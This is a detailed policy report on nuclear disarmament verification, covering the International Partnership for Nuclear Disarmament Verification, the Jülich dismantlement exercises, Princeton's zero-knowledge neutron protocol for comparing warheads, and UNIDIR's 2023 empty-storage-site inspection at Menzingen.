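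The main recommendation was that governments begin an international process to identify gaps in verification and develop methods together. NTI's model was the Group of Scientific Experts. Governments set up that group in 1976 to work on monitoring a nuclear test ban, and it continued for more than 20 years. Hinderstein argued that such work can hold back arms control or advance it. In her account, negotiators agreed to ban even the smallest nuclear tests because scientists told them a complete ban could be verified.

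The test ban is a mixed precedent, since the treaty came long after seismology was good enough to verify it. Verification probably helped bring the treaty about in the 1990s because the governments concerned had already decided they wanted one.

### How the proposal became policy

In October 2014 the State Department hosted a briefing on the reports at the United Nations, according to NTI's *Verification Pilot Project*. Gottemoeller announced the new partnership in Prague on 4 December. She called NTI a "prime partner, providing intellectual energy and resources," as NTI reported at the time. A State Department official said in an email, quoted in Morley's *State Dept., NTI Partner on Verification* (2015), that the department had never before joined with an outside body to bring together experts from non-nuclear-weapon states in this way. NTI's president, Joan Rohlfing, called the partnership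 "a true Track 1.5 effort."

Accounts differ on whose idea the partnership was. In its announcement, NTI presented the launch as the adoption of its key recommendation. Bednarek (2020), an NTI programme officer, was more cautious in *IPNDV in the context of the upcoming NPT RevCon*, tracing the partnership to "independent efforts" by NTI and the State Department, both of which had called for an international group of experts.

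Friedt (2015), a senior State Department official, gave the government's version in *Disarmament Verification and the NPT Ahead*, a speech in Vienna while the first meeting was still under way. She credited NTI with helping to carry out the plan but did not mention NTI's reports. She named other precedents for the plan, including the British-Norwegian exercises and American technical work with Britain.

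She also explained why the department wanted new methods. Under New START, inspectors confirm the host's claim that an object on a missile is not nuclear. At lower numbers of weapons, a treaty would probably require them to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead. This is much harder because a simple detector can show that an object is not nuclear but cannot authenticate a warhead.

"Independent" seems too strong, given that Gottemoeller had advised NTI's project from the beginning. The government had its own reasons and research to draw on, and it might have started something similar anyway. NTI contributed a written proposal, a network of experts and an offer to do much of the organising, while the State Department had the authority to invite other governments, which NTI lacked. Hinderstein has joked that making recommendations from outside government can feel like "shouting into a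 hurricane," but in this case she had been talking to the right officials for two years.

### How the partnership works

The partnership first met in Washington on 19 and 20 March 2015. NTI's *International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification Kickoff Meeting* (2015) lists as participants the European Union and 26 countries, 23 of them non-nuclear-weapon states. On the first day, the delegates heard about the American warhead stockpile, New START inspections and earlier joint research. On the second, NTI presented its pilot project and the delegates discussed what to work on. Assistant Secretary of State Frank Rose and NTI vice president Andrew Bieniawski jointly summed up the meeting and proposed the next steps.

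The State Department led the partnership, and NTI acted as its unofficial secretariat. Together they recruited members and planned the agenda. NTI's staff also took part in the working groups, publicised the results, and presented the partnership to diplomats at the UN and at NPT meetings. The member countries did most of the technical work, in groups whose co-chairs decided how to run the sessions.

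The second plenary, in Oslo in November 2015, set up three working groups, on monitoring objectives, on-site inspections, and technical problems. According to the news site CBRNE Central, delegates also visited the Norwegian institute that had taken part in the exercises with Britain, where they saw some of the procedures and equipment.

The partnership's first phase dealt with dismantling a single weapon and ended at a plenary in Buenos Aires. The second phase, which began in early 2018, covered declarations, reductions and the technologies for checking them, and included the first practical exercises. The third began in 2020 and had to move online almost immediately because of the pandemic.

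Attendance stayed fairly steady until then. The figures below come from NTI, Bieniawski's *Third Plenary of the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification Advances Discussions*, and CBRNE Central (2020). They exclude the European Union and the Holy See.

| Meeting | Countries attending |
|---|---|
| Washington, March 2015 | 26 |
| Oslo, November 2015 | 25 |
| Japan, June 2016 | 25 |
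| London, December 2018 | 24 |
| Ottawa, December 2019 | 24 |
| Online, end of 2021 | 11 |
| Brussels, June 2022 | 19 |
| Geneva, June 2024 | 20 |

The comparison is rough because the later meetings were not all full plenaries, but it suggests that not all of the partnership's 30 current partners are active.

Several governments shared the costs. Norway, Japan and Australia hosted meetings, and Sandia National Laboratories hosted one in New Mexico. The NNSA, the American nuclear weapons agency, has supported the partnership since it began, according to a speech by Corey Hinderstein, who had moved from NTI to a senior post at the agency (Hinderstein 2024, *Acting Principal Deputy Administrator Corey Hinderstein Remarks at the International Partnership*). Germany's foreign ministry paid for the development of the largest exercises. It is unclear how NTI and the State Department divided the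 central costs, or how much of the "resources" Gottemoeller mentioned was money rather than staff time.

### Fourteen steps

The partnership's best-known product is a model that divides the dismantlement of a warhead into 14 steps. It starts when a crew removes the weapon from its missile or aircraft. The weapon then goes through storage and transport to a dismantlement plant, where technicians separate the fissile material from the explosives. The remaining steps follow the parts until their final disposal. This path is much longer than the one in the British-Norwegian exercise of 2009 and starts earlier, as VERTIC had recommended.

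Inspectors' tasks vary by step. During storage and transport, they mainly need to know that a container is still the same one and that nobody has opened it. They can check this with seals, unique tags and cameras. At step 8, the dismantlement itself, they have to do as the British inspectors did in Norway and control the room instead of watching the work.

The model is useful partly because a break at any step can undo the work done at all the others. Suppose that inspectors had a 99% chance of keeping track of a warhead at each step, and that the steps were independent. Their chance of keeping track of it through the whole process would be

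0.99¹⁴ ≈ 0.87

The 99% figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real values. But it shows why designers want overlapping safeguards at each step, so that a failed seal does not end the inspection.

At the end of the first phase, after more than 40 reports and papers, the partners concluded in their Key Judgment that existing ideas for equipment and procedures "should make possible multilaterally monitored nuclear warhead dismantlement" while protecting secrets and keeping the work safe. Bednarek inferred that inspections by several countries could serve the NPT's commitment to disarmament without breaking its ban on spreading weapons knowledge.

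The partners worded this cautiously, writing of "potentially applicable" technologies, and they reached their judgement before the practical exercises meant to test it. Several years later the National Academies still rated warhead confirmation techniques as immature. The judgement also concerned weapons that a government hands over for dismantlement, and did not show that inspectors could find any it keeps back.

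Still, agreement among more than 20 governments had some value. The Key Judgment rejected both the view that secrecy made outside inspection of dismantlement impossible and the view that the nuclear powers were exaggerating the difficulty. Before 2015, an official from a non-nuclear-weapon state could easily have believed either one. France, Britain and the United States had taken part in the work behind the judgment.

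NTI also addressed the problem of trust in equipment by backing the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers competed to write a warhead-checking program that looked correct but would let a cheating country pass. Linus Åkesson won. The contest illustrated why the British and Norwegian designers had struggled to make the software in their information barrier easy to check.

### The exercises at Jülich

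France and Germany tested step 8 in practice at the first Nuclear Disarmament Verification exercise, or NuDiVe, held in September 2019 at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre. About 30 experts from 13 countries took part, according to *NuDiVe 2022 Exercise*, a notice by the Global Partnership, a group of governments that funds work against weapons proliferation. The experts played hosts and inspectors in a fictitious nuclear-weapon state, with a radioactive substitute for the warhead's material. The organisers focused on the inspection procedures and how the two teams dealt with each other.

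They repeated the exercise from 4 to 8 April 2022, with more advanced measuring equipment and changes based on an evaluation of the first round. Seven inspectors faced seven hosts, according to the University of Hamburg's *International Exercise on Nuclear Disarmament* (2022). The mock warhead contained barium and californium instead of plutonium. Radioactive barium emits gamma rays and californium emits neutrons. Plutonium produces both, but is much more dangerous to use.

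The site made this possible because Jülich's radiochemical laboratories already had the licence required to handle radioactive sources, as Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Focus on nuclear disarmament* (2022) explained. The players also had to obey the laboratories' rules on access and radiation safety. Irmgard Niemeyer, who heads nuclear safeguards research at Jülich, said that this made the exercise more realistic than one in an ordinary building.

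The reported lessons were mostly practical. Høibråten, who led the inspectors, said that working with real equipment had revealed problems nobody had foreseen at a desk, including time management. Elaine Kanasewich, who served on the host team and also led the inspectors, stressed how much trust the process needed. Afterwards, members wanted to study disposal of the material, inspections in hostile environments, and how to deal with large numbers of warheads instead of one (NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise*).

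NTI concluded that nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states could create a credible inspection process together. The exercises support a narrower conclusion, that people from a dozen countries could learn a common procedure and carry it out in a working radiation laboratory. Like the British-Norwegian exercise, they did not establish how often inspectors would catch a cheating host. Kanasewich's remark about trust is a little worrying here, because inspections are most necessary when trust is low.

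The University of Hamburg's *Disarmament verification* describes the two NuDiVe rounds as the first open multilateral disarmament exercises. The word "open" distinguishes them from LETTERPRESS, which the Quad had already run but gave out fairly little about. The NuDiVe organisers put their full documentation online.

### The Belgian measurements and other demonstrations

Belgium organised a different kind of test in 2019. Experts from several countries spent ten days at the Belgian Nuclear Research Centre trying out methods of detecting whether a container held nuclear material.

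Inspectors checking the containers that leave a dismantlement room need to be able to confirm both the presence and the absence of nuclear material. Confirming its absence can be harder, because a weak signal may come from an empty container or a well-shielded one. The demonstration addressed only one part of warhead authentication.

The partnership held five exercises and demonstrations in its second phase, including those at Jülich and in Belgium. The others included work on detecting high explosives. Inspectors who can locate both the explosives and the fissile material can confirm that technicians have separated the two, which leaves the weapon unable to produce a nuclear explosion.

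IPNDV returned to information barriers at a Geneva meeting in June 2024, where the partners spent a full day on a tabletop exercise about one, according to the meeting's *Agenda*.

### Russia and China leave

Russia and China attended the first phase as observers but took no part in the second, according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026*. When the partnership began, Stephen Young of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Morley that solving the biggest verification problems would eventually require Chinese and Russian technical experts "in the room," and that both governments had been unwilling to discuss those problems.

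Neither government's exact reasons for leaving are clear, but a paper China submitted to an NPT meeting in 2025 hints at its thinking. In it, China supported verification in principle but argued that the parties to a treaty should negotiate the specific measures among themselves. A forum led by the State Department, with mostly American allies or partners as members, does not fit that approach very well.

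Their absence limits what the partnership can achieve. Russian and Chinese officials would have to accept any method used in the kind of treaty Washington now wants, and they may distrust equipment they had no part in designing. NTI's pilot project had included a Russian expert, who could take part as an individual without committing Moscow. VERTIC held its own talks with Chinese officials and scholars in the partnership's early years. Both cases suggest that private meetings can sometimes include people whose governments would not send a delegation.

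### A substitute for disarmament?

A sceptic could see the partnership as a way for nuclear-weapon states to appear active on disarmament while keeping their weapons. The timing of the launch gives some support to this view. Gottemoeller announced the partnership four days before a conference in Vienna on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. The United States had declined to attend the previous two conferences, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and it was under pressure from countries that wanted faster progress. In her speech the following March, Friedt said that Washington would take its "clear commitment to disarmament" to the NPT conference a month later, and she presented the partnership as part of that commitment.

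Like the British programme, the partnership therefore had a diplomatic purpose from the beginning. Plant's warning that other countries could end up providing "diplomatic cover" applies more strongly to the partnership, because it involved many more countries. But a diplomatic purpose does not make the technical work worthless. There is also little sign that the partnership delayed any negotiations, since none on warheads were under way.

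Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, also object on technical grounds. They doubt that verification has to be so complicated. In January 2025 the co-chairs of the treaty's working group on verification argued that it should be "as simple as possible." They would concentrate on fissile material, which every nuclear weapon requires, and have the IAEA place it under safeguards. Under this approach, inspectors would not need access to secret weapon information.

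This could work for a country giving up all its weapons. Inspectors would care less about what happened to each warhead than about whether any plutonium or highly enriched uranium was missing at the end. It would work less well for two rivals each reducing from, say, 1,500 warheads to 1,000. They would keep large stocks of weapon material, so safeguards on the rest could not show how many warheads remained. The 14 steps were designed for something closer to the second case, which is also more likely to arise first.

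Some of the partnership's members have tried to prevent governments from using research as an excuse to delay disarmament. In 2025 a group that included Germany, Japan, Norway and Britain said that efforts to understand verification and irreversibility were "not a pre-requisite" for starting nuclear disarmament.

Defenders of the partnership usually say that it trained people. Hinderstein said in 2024 that only a handful of countries had deep experience of disarmament verification ten years earlier, and that dozens of experts from 30 countries had since written more than 60 papers and tried out equipment together. She also thought that officials spoke more frankly there than at formal meetings, because nobody had to read out a prepared statement. She was not a neutral witness, because she had led the project that proposed the partnership and then joined an agency that supported it.

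Germany offers better evidence. Its foreign ministry nominated Niemeyer as one of its three experts in 2015. Within seven years, her centre at Jülich had hosted two international exercises, which the University of Hamburg helped to design. The centre had long worked on nuclear safeguards, but the partnership gave German researchers a reason to apply this expertise to warheads and colleagues in other countries to work with. It is harder to say how much members gained if they only sent a delegate to meetings.

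### The UN takes up the subject

The United Nations has its own expert groups on disarmament verification. Two groups of government experts reported in 2019 and 2023. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly decided to establish a third group with a longer and more technical mandate. The UN secretary-general will choose its 21 members for their expertise, and they will not represent their governments. They will meet in Geneva and Vienna for four two-week sessions between January 2027 and September 2029.

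Their programme covers nearly the whole disarmament process, starting with the declarations that NTI's experts studied and with the removal of deployed warheads. It continues through dismantlement and the storage of components to the closure of weapons plants and international safeguards on the remaining material. The group will also consider missiles and other means of delivery.

The partnership probably helped lead to the scientific group. Brazil and Norway, which introduced the resolution, are both members, and several of the group's subjects match the 14 steps. But the idea of such a group also has other sources, including NTI's 2014 reports and a 2017 study by VERTIC. VERTIC was still working on the idea in June 2026, when Grant Christopher, one of its programme directors, was due to present a paper on the new group with Noel Stott at a conference in Uppsala (Alva Myrdal Centre's *Programme*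 (2026)).

The vote was 170 to 2, with Russia and the United States against and Iran and Israel abstaining. Russia had already stayed away from the partnership's later work, but the United States had launched the partnership, so its vote was a marked change. The UN group will therefore begin its work without the support of the two governments with the most nuclear warheads.

German researchers have moved quickly to influence the new UN group. Jülich leads the Expert Panel on Nuclear Disarmament Verification, or EXPAND, whose members come from research institutions and serve in a personal capacity. Germany's foreign ministry funds the panel, as it funded the development of NuDiVe. The panel is reviewing existing methods and gaps so that the UN group, which has only eight weeks of meetings, does not have to start from the beginning. EXPAND presented its research to delegates at the 2026 NPT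 conference and will publish six policy memos in Geneva on 10 December, according to UNIDIR's *Exploring verification pathways* (2026).

### The partnership in 2025 and 2026

The partnership was still active in 2025, when members met in Oslo from 2 to 6 June to work on papers about irreversibility, confidence in verification, and the elements of a general strategy. They also discussed possible new work, including exercises on transporting warheads and a larger role for satellites and other national means of monitoring. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace counted 28 participating countries, plus the European Union and the Vatican. These are probably the same 30 partners that NTI counted the year before.

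The organisation's report, published in March 2026, still lists the United States as a participant, and NTI still describes the State Department as joint leader. But it is unclear whether the department still pays for any of the work, or how active American officials are. Hinderstein said in June 2024 that the NNSA hoped to increase its involvement. Since then the government has changed, both agencies have lost money for this kind of work, and the United States has voted against the UN group. The partnership's current phase is also uncertain, since NTI's page refers to a third phase and the University of Hamburg to a fourth.

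NTI is now asking non-nuclear-weapon states to do more. Its September 2026 paper, *Reducing Nuclear Risks*, offers them six options for investment, which NTI developed through interviews with experts around the world. The first two concern nuclear tests, which have become a more urgent subject since the United States accused China of testing and President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing "on an equal basis."

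The first option is for a small coalition of technically advanced countries to improve the detection of very small nuclear tests. They would deploy prototype sensors and combine seismic data with satellite images and measurements of radioactive particles in the air. They would also set off conventional explosions to test whether analysts could find them without being told when or where to look. This would fix one weakness of NRDC's 1987 experiment in Kazakhstan, in which the seismologists knew about the explosions in advance. Governments without nuclear weapons could pay for all of this and do it on their own territory.

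NTI also proposes that the five recognised nuclear powers adopt voluntary standards of openness at their test sites. The Arms Control Association and other private experts made a similar proposal in 2005. Non-nuclear-weapon states could start the discussions and pay for the meetings, but the nuclear powers would have to agree to report on their own sites.

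## Princeton and UNIDIR: experiments on warheads and empty storage sites

The exercises in Norway and at Jülich tested how inspectors could follow a warhead through dismantlement, but not how they could tell that it was real. Two small groups of experts have tried different ways around this problem. Researchers at Princeton University designed a measurement that compares two warheads without recording anything secret about either one. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, studied how inspectors could confirm that a storage site contains no warheads, and in March 2023 it tested a procedure at an old Swiss missile base.

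### A proof that gives nothing else away

Alexander Glaser, a physicist at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, traced his idea for verifying warheads to a lunch with David Dobkin, a computer scientist who was then dean of the faculty. Glaser said he wanted to confirm that a warhead was real without learning anything else about it, and Dobkin replied that computer scientists call this a zero-knowledge proof. According to the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory's *Physicists developing novel technique that could facilitate nuclear disarmament* (2014), Glaser then recruited Boaz Barak, a cryptography expert at Microsoft, and Robert Goldston, a former director of the laboratory, which had the neutrons Glaser needed.

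A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, explains the idea with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and pours the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts those. If the totals match, the bags held the same number. He still cannot work out that number, because he does not know how many marbles were in the buckets before.

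In the warhead version, neutrons take the place of marbles. Inspectors want to compare a warhead offered for dismantlement with a reference warhead that they have chosen from a deployed missile. A beam of fast neutrons passes through each object, and an array of detectors on the far side counts those that get through. The resulting pattern is like an X-ray of the weapon, so the inspectors must never see it. In their 2012 design, the researchers started each pair of detector arrays with identical random values, like Alice's buckets. They soon switched to a simpler scheme, which they published in *Nature* in 2014:

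1. The two sides agree on a total count, roughly what each detector would record with nothing in the beam.
2. The host works out how many neutrons a true warhead should add to each detector. In private, it preloads the detector with the rest of the total.
3. The inspector chooses which preloaded set to use on the reference warhead and which on the other object.
4. The host exposes both objects to the beam, and the inspector counts the totals.

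If the objects match, every detector shows about the agreed total and the picture is blank.

In a talk at Los Alamos, a U.S. weapons laboratory, Glaser (2015) showed simulations with a total of 5,000 counts. Suppose a true warhead adds 2,000 counts to a particular detector, so the host preloads 3,000. Neutrons arrive at random, and the typical scatter in a count is its square root, here √5,000 ≈ 71. If the host has swapped a part for something that lets through 300 more neutrons, the detector will read about 5,300. The extra 300 is 300/71 ≈ 4.2 times the typical scatter, a deviation that chance alone would produce in only about one reading in 45,000.

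Smaller deviations are common in a large array. *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, describes a design with 367 detectors. Even with a true warhead, about 17 of them would miss the total by more than two standard deviations, and one would probably miss it by more than three. Inspectors therefore have to judge the array as a whole.

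### Why the preload has to be random

If the host put exactly 3,000 counts into the detector every time, the average total would still be 5,000, but all the randomness would come from the 2,000 neutrons that passed through the warhead. The readings would scatter by only √2,000 ≈ 45. An inspector who saw enough repeated measurements could work out this scatter, square it and recover the secret number. Doing the same for every detector would gradually reveal the picture.

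The host avoids this by making the preload with a neutron source, so that it varies at random around 3,000. The variances of the two parts then add up:

3,000 + 2,000 = 5,000

The total now scatters by 71 at every detector, however many neutrons the warhead lets through. The inspector could have generated the same numbers at home on a computer, so she learns nothing about the weapon from them.

The inspector's choice in step 3 deals with another danger. A dishonest host could preload one set of detectors to suit a fake and the other to suit the reference warhead. There is an even chance that the inspector will use them the wrong way round, and then neither picture will be blank. Glaser put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. (If every mix-up shows, the exact figure after five is 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%.)

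Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, worked out a larger case, with one reference warhead, nine fakes, and a test that misses a mismatch 10% of the time. The host escapes if the one honest preload happens to go to the reference warhead, or if the test misses the mix-up:

1/10 + (9/10 × 1/10) = 0.19

A second round would reduce this further. A cheating host also risks exposing its secrets, because any picture that is not blank shows something about the preload.

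### Steel and aluminium cubes

The Princeton researchers first tested the method in simulations of the British Test Object, a 19-centimetre ball that weapons scientists use to calibrate imaging systems. It has concentric shells of ordinary materials such as tungsten and steel. According to Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*, the simulations indicated that the method should reveal whether someone had removed the tungsten or replaced it with lead. Glaser and colleagues had found earlier that 60 to 65 detectors were enough to catch the lead version more than 99% of the time, with a test that wrongly flagged 5% of true objects.

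Sébastien Philippe, then a graduate student, led the first physical experiment, published in 2016. He and his colleagues arranged two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium in patterns under an aluminium hood. An inch of steel weakens the neutron beam by 44%, and an inch of aluminium by 27%.

The detectors were glass tubes of gel containing tiny superheated droplets. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, which stays in the gel until someone pressurizes the tube. The host can therefore preload a tube by exposing it to neutrons, and anyone can count the bubbles afterwards. Unlike the British-Norwegian information barrier, the tubes have no electronics to tamper with.

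The team placed seven tubes behind the cubes and added up ten exposures of about four minutes each, aiming for 1,191 bubbles per tube. They compared one identical pattern and four altered ones with the reference. For a true match, a statistic combining the deviations of all seven tubes should be about 7.

| Pattern under the hood | Combined deviation | Chance of a true match doing as badly |
|---|---|---|
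| Identical to the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | 453.4 | less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | 132.7 | less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 87.8 | about 3 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The last result is weaker than the others because inspectors would catch the substitution if they rejected anything with a probability below 5%, but would miss it if they set the limit at 1%. Philippe and colleagues recommended repeating the test in such cases. Higher counts would also help, because the scatter grows only as the square root of the total count.

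The experiment showed that the blank picture works in practice and that the noise behaves as the theory predicts. It used no uranium or plutonium, and only one viewing angle and one neutron energy, so a fake that looked right from that angle would have passed. The full protocol lets inspectors ask for other angles and energies to prevent this, but nobody tested this option.

### Objections from a weapons laboratory

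Steve Fetter, who had helped to analyse the measurements on the *Slava*, called the approach elegant but said that "the main question is whether it can be implemented in practice." A panel at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons, examined this question in detail. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues reported the panel's findings in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*.

The panel's most basic point was that the method shows only that objects are alike. If the host presented only empty containers, they would all match. The inspectors therefore need a reference warhead they trust, kept under an unbroken chain of custody and present at every later measurement. The British and Norwegian researchers also left this initialization problem unsolved. It seems the most serious objection, since better detectors cannot remove it.

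The panel also worried that a faulty measurement could reveal details of the warhead. If an object sits slightly out of line, its edges will appear in the picture. If the neutron beam fails altogether, the detectors will contain only the preload, which is a negative image of the warhead. Errors too small to notice in one inspection could add up over many. Inspectors would also want to see the equipment reject a fake, but every rejection reveals part of the preload. Glaser and colleagues had already suggested mixing up the detectors before counting, so that nobody knows which position each came from. The panel thought this might work but was not sure that the spread of the counts alone would be harmless.

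The panel also noticed an awkward difference from cryptography. In a true zero-knowledge proof, Bob cannot convince anyone else of the result, because he could have made up the record of the exchange. Two disarming countries would usually want their result to convince others, since other governments would need to be sure that the two had not faked it together.

The panel did like the idea of letting inspectors choose the equipment and the object at the last moment, and thought it could be useful with other kinds of detector too.

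Later researchers have worked on some of the weaknesses. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes a version in which the host puts a filter of secret composition in the beam, so that inspectors see only the combined effect of the filter and the weapon's core. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (2020) describes a design in which the inspector makes the bubble detectors herself and records how each one scatters a laser beam, so that she can tell if the host has replaced one. There is still no finished system. In 2023, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* described the best protocol as "still not entirely formulated".

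### Who paid for the Princeton work

Private money helped start the project. Global Zero, a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, gave $162,500, and the US State Department gave $100,000, according to Princeton University. Global Zero's contribution was probably the seed grant that the Simons Foundation of Vancouver had channelled through it. Microsoft contributed in kind.

Most of the money came later, from the government. The NNSA committed $3.5 million over five years, more than 20 times what Global Zero had given. It also funded the 2016 experiment through a university consortium. Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton demonstrate a novel physical technique* (2016) lists two foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, as additional supporters. MacArthur later left the nuclear field.

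Although based at a university, the project depended on the government for facilities and money. The neutron source and the shielded room were at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, which the US Department of Energy owns and the university manages. But the idea came from academics, and a small grant kept the project going until a government agency was willing to pay for the experiments.

### Checking that nothing is there

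UNIDIR's project began with tactical weapons, which are normally kept in storage rather than on missiles or aircraft. In a 2017 UNIDIR paper, Pavel Podvig and Javier Serrat proposed that the United States and Russia move these weapons to central depots, far from the bases that would use them. Inspectors could then visit the bases to confirm that the weapons were gone. In *Menzingen Verification Experiment*, Podvig (2023) estimated that such an agreement could cover about 100 American bombs in Europe and up to 1,800 Russian weapons. Russia would empty about 35 storage sites near its bases and keep 12 national ones.

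Proving that a site holds no warheads requires the host to reveal much less secret information than authenticating a warhead does, because inspectors never have to measure a warhead. At an emptied site, the host claims that no object is a warhead. If this is true, a full radiation reading from any container reveals nothing about weapon design, so inspectors can see it directly. The host also does not have to declare the number or types of warheads it owns, because the permitted number at the site is zero.

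Inspectors need some idea of what they are looking for, such as the smallest container that could hold a bomb. For this, each side can rely on what it already knows about the other's weapons. New START worked in a similar way. Its neutron test for non-nuclear objects made sense only if each side believed the other's warheads contained plutonium, but neither side had to say that they did.

This approach suits known storage sites, which have distinctive fences and bunkers. It would be far harder to prove that a whole country had no nuclear weapons, because inspectors might have to enter almost any building. The agreement would also leave all the warheads in existence, so a government could move them back in a crisis. Podvig answered that other countries would see the warheads being moved. He considered this reversibility acceptable, as the United States and Russia had when New START left their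 stored warheads uncounted.

### The inspection at Menzingen

UNIDIR organised the experiment with the Swiss Armed Forces, Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, Glaser's group at Princeton and Open Nuclear Network (ONN). The armed forces provided the site, a former anti-aircraft missile station near Menzingen with 32 hardened bunkers. The site measured about 600 by 400 metres, similar in size to the secured area of a working weapon store. Six participants played inspectors, six played hosts and six observed.

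On 6 March 2023 the inspectors gave notice by email that they would arrive in Lucerne. Under the rules, they did not name the site until the morning of 8 March, although everyone already knew which site it was. In a real inspection, the host would then have an hour to impose a lockdown that stopped any container or vehicle large enough to hold a warhead from leaving. At the site, the hosts handed over a diagram that marked every building as a possible weapon store or an auxiliary building. The inspectors split into two groups and walked around the site to check the diagram.

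The diagram left out some harmless structures, including a barbecue area, but also a bunker that looked identical to the weapon stores. The hosts said it belonged to the launch control system and refused to open it. The inspectors photographed its doors with an instant camera and recorded a formal challenge.

They then went inside two of the marked bunkers to inspect them. In one, a wooden frame under a tarpaulin represented the type of vault in which the United States keeps bombs in Europe. The hosts pushed in the tarpaulin from both sides to show that there was no room for a warhead. In the other, an inspector partly lifted a container, which suggested that it weighed less than 100 kilograms, and a host tapped it to show that it was hollow. Podvig found such simple checks surprisingly effective, although some need a cooperative host.

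The experience changed his mind about the diagram. He concluded that inspectors should have the right to enter any building on the site, with sensitive equipment covered, instead of relying on the host's labels.

### A false alarm

The radiation measurements took place in four other bunkers. Two held containers of radioactive material, californium in one and depleted uranium in the other, and two held empty containers. The inspectors did not know which bunkers held the radioactive material.

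For the neutron test, they measured the natural background outside the bunkers and counted 13 neutrons in 150 seconds. They set the alarm at four times the usual scatter above this:

13 + 4√13 ≈ 28

The container with californium gave 4,485 counts, far above the limit. But the empty one gave 45, so the inspectors recorded an anomaly and reported that they could not confirm the absence of nuclear weapons.

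After the exercise, the team removed the sources and measured the same bunker again. This time the count was 1.5, so neutrons from the californium next door had probably leaked through during the exercise. The alarm would not have gone off if the inspectors had measured the background inside the bunker without the container, but the rules did not let them move it.

Uranium gives off few neutrons, so the Princeton team used its own gamma-ray device for the other two containers. To check for shielding, an operator places a radioactive source behind the container and measures how much of its radiation gets through, then removes the source and measures the container alone. The depleted uranium gave 1,744 counts, against an alarm limit of 52. The empty container passed narrowly, with 130 counts above background in the energy range for plutonium, against a limit of 146. The team suspected that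 the count was high because they had pointed the detector at a wall for the background reading and at the doors for the inspection.

One of the two empty containers set off a false alarm, and the other nearly did. Lepowsky, Kreutle and two colleagues later published the lessons from their test in a journal article, *Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe* (2023). The mistakes were useful because they came from thick walls and crowded bunkers, which a laboratory test would probably have left out. New START inspectors had avoided most of these problems by measuring outdoors.

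The opposite error, missing a real warhead, would be more dangerous. A host could hide a radioactive source nearby during the background measurement and remove it before the inspection. This would raise the alarm threshold, and a warhead might then go undetected. The scientists acknowledged the problem, but the exercise did not include an attempt to cheat.

### Watching the site from space

A host breaking the agreement would probably start moving weapons as soon as it received notice of an inspection, well before the lockdown. It could have 24 to 48 hours. ONN therefore tested whether commercial satellites could monitor the site during that time.

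It approached six companies, and two could provide images at suitable times. They took four images in the 44 hours before the planned arrival. The weather was cloudy, but two of the images came from radar, which works through cloud. One showed what may have been a vehicle on an exit ramp, close to a building whose label the inspectors later challenged. Older images had already revealed several structures that were missing from the diagram.

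Four images in 44 hours leave long gaps in which a single truck could easily escape notice. Podvig and his co-authors argued that removing all the weapons from a site would take many vehicles and guards, and that a host could never be sure which satellites the other side had hired. The risk of detection might deter a government from cheating, but this kind of imaging is not continuous monitoring. Podvig and his co-authors also doubted that nongovernmental groups could act as independent monitors, because buying images for a particular hour was so expensive.

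The Dutch, Norwegian and Swiss governments funded the project, which also drew on UNIDIR's core funding. UNIDIR named no foundation among the funders, but one of its partners, Open Nuclear Network, had private backing as a programme of the One Earth Future Foundation.

### What they could not do without a weapons laboratory

Neither group could test its method on a real warhead. For the Princeton method, a nuclear-weapon state would have to supply the warheads, and its own scientists would have to calculate the preloads and decide whether it is safe to fire neutrons at a weapon. At Menzingen, the californium and depleted uranium showed that the detectors worked, but only laboratories with warheads could find out how strong a signal a particular warhead would give inside its own container, or how much shielding could hide it.

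Access to sites also limited the experiments. Switzerland, which has no nuclear weapons, lent a base it no longer used. No nuclear-armed state has opened an active weapon storage site for this kind of test.

The Menzingen experiment nevertheless got much closer to realistic conditions than the Princeton one, and needed only a cooperative army and a few government grants, mostly because UNIDIR had chosen an easier question. That was a good choice, because Washington wants the next treaty to cover Russia's tactical weapons and warhead authentication is not ready.

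### UNIDIR's later work and the fissile material panel

UNIDIR published the complete inspection protocol from Menzingen, so other groups can reuse it. It also presented the results at a meeting to prepare for the NPT's 2026 conference, according to UNIDIR's *Nuclear Disarmament Verification in Practice*.

In 2025 Podvig and Tamara Patton extended the idea in a study called *Verification Without a Treaty*. As summarised in *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, they proposed that a government could prove its compliance unilaterally by following a detailed protocol with open data and perhaps independent observers. Their proposal has become more relevant since New START expired. A government could invite observers to an empty storage site without negotiating anything, but proving how many warheads it has on its missiles would be harder.

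UNIDIR is also helping to bring other researchers' work to diplomats, including the six memos that the German-led expert panel EXPAND is due to present at the UN's Geneva headquarters on 10 December.

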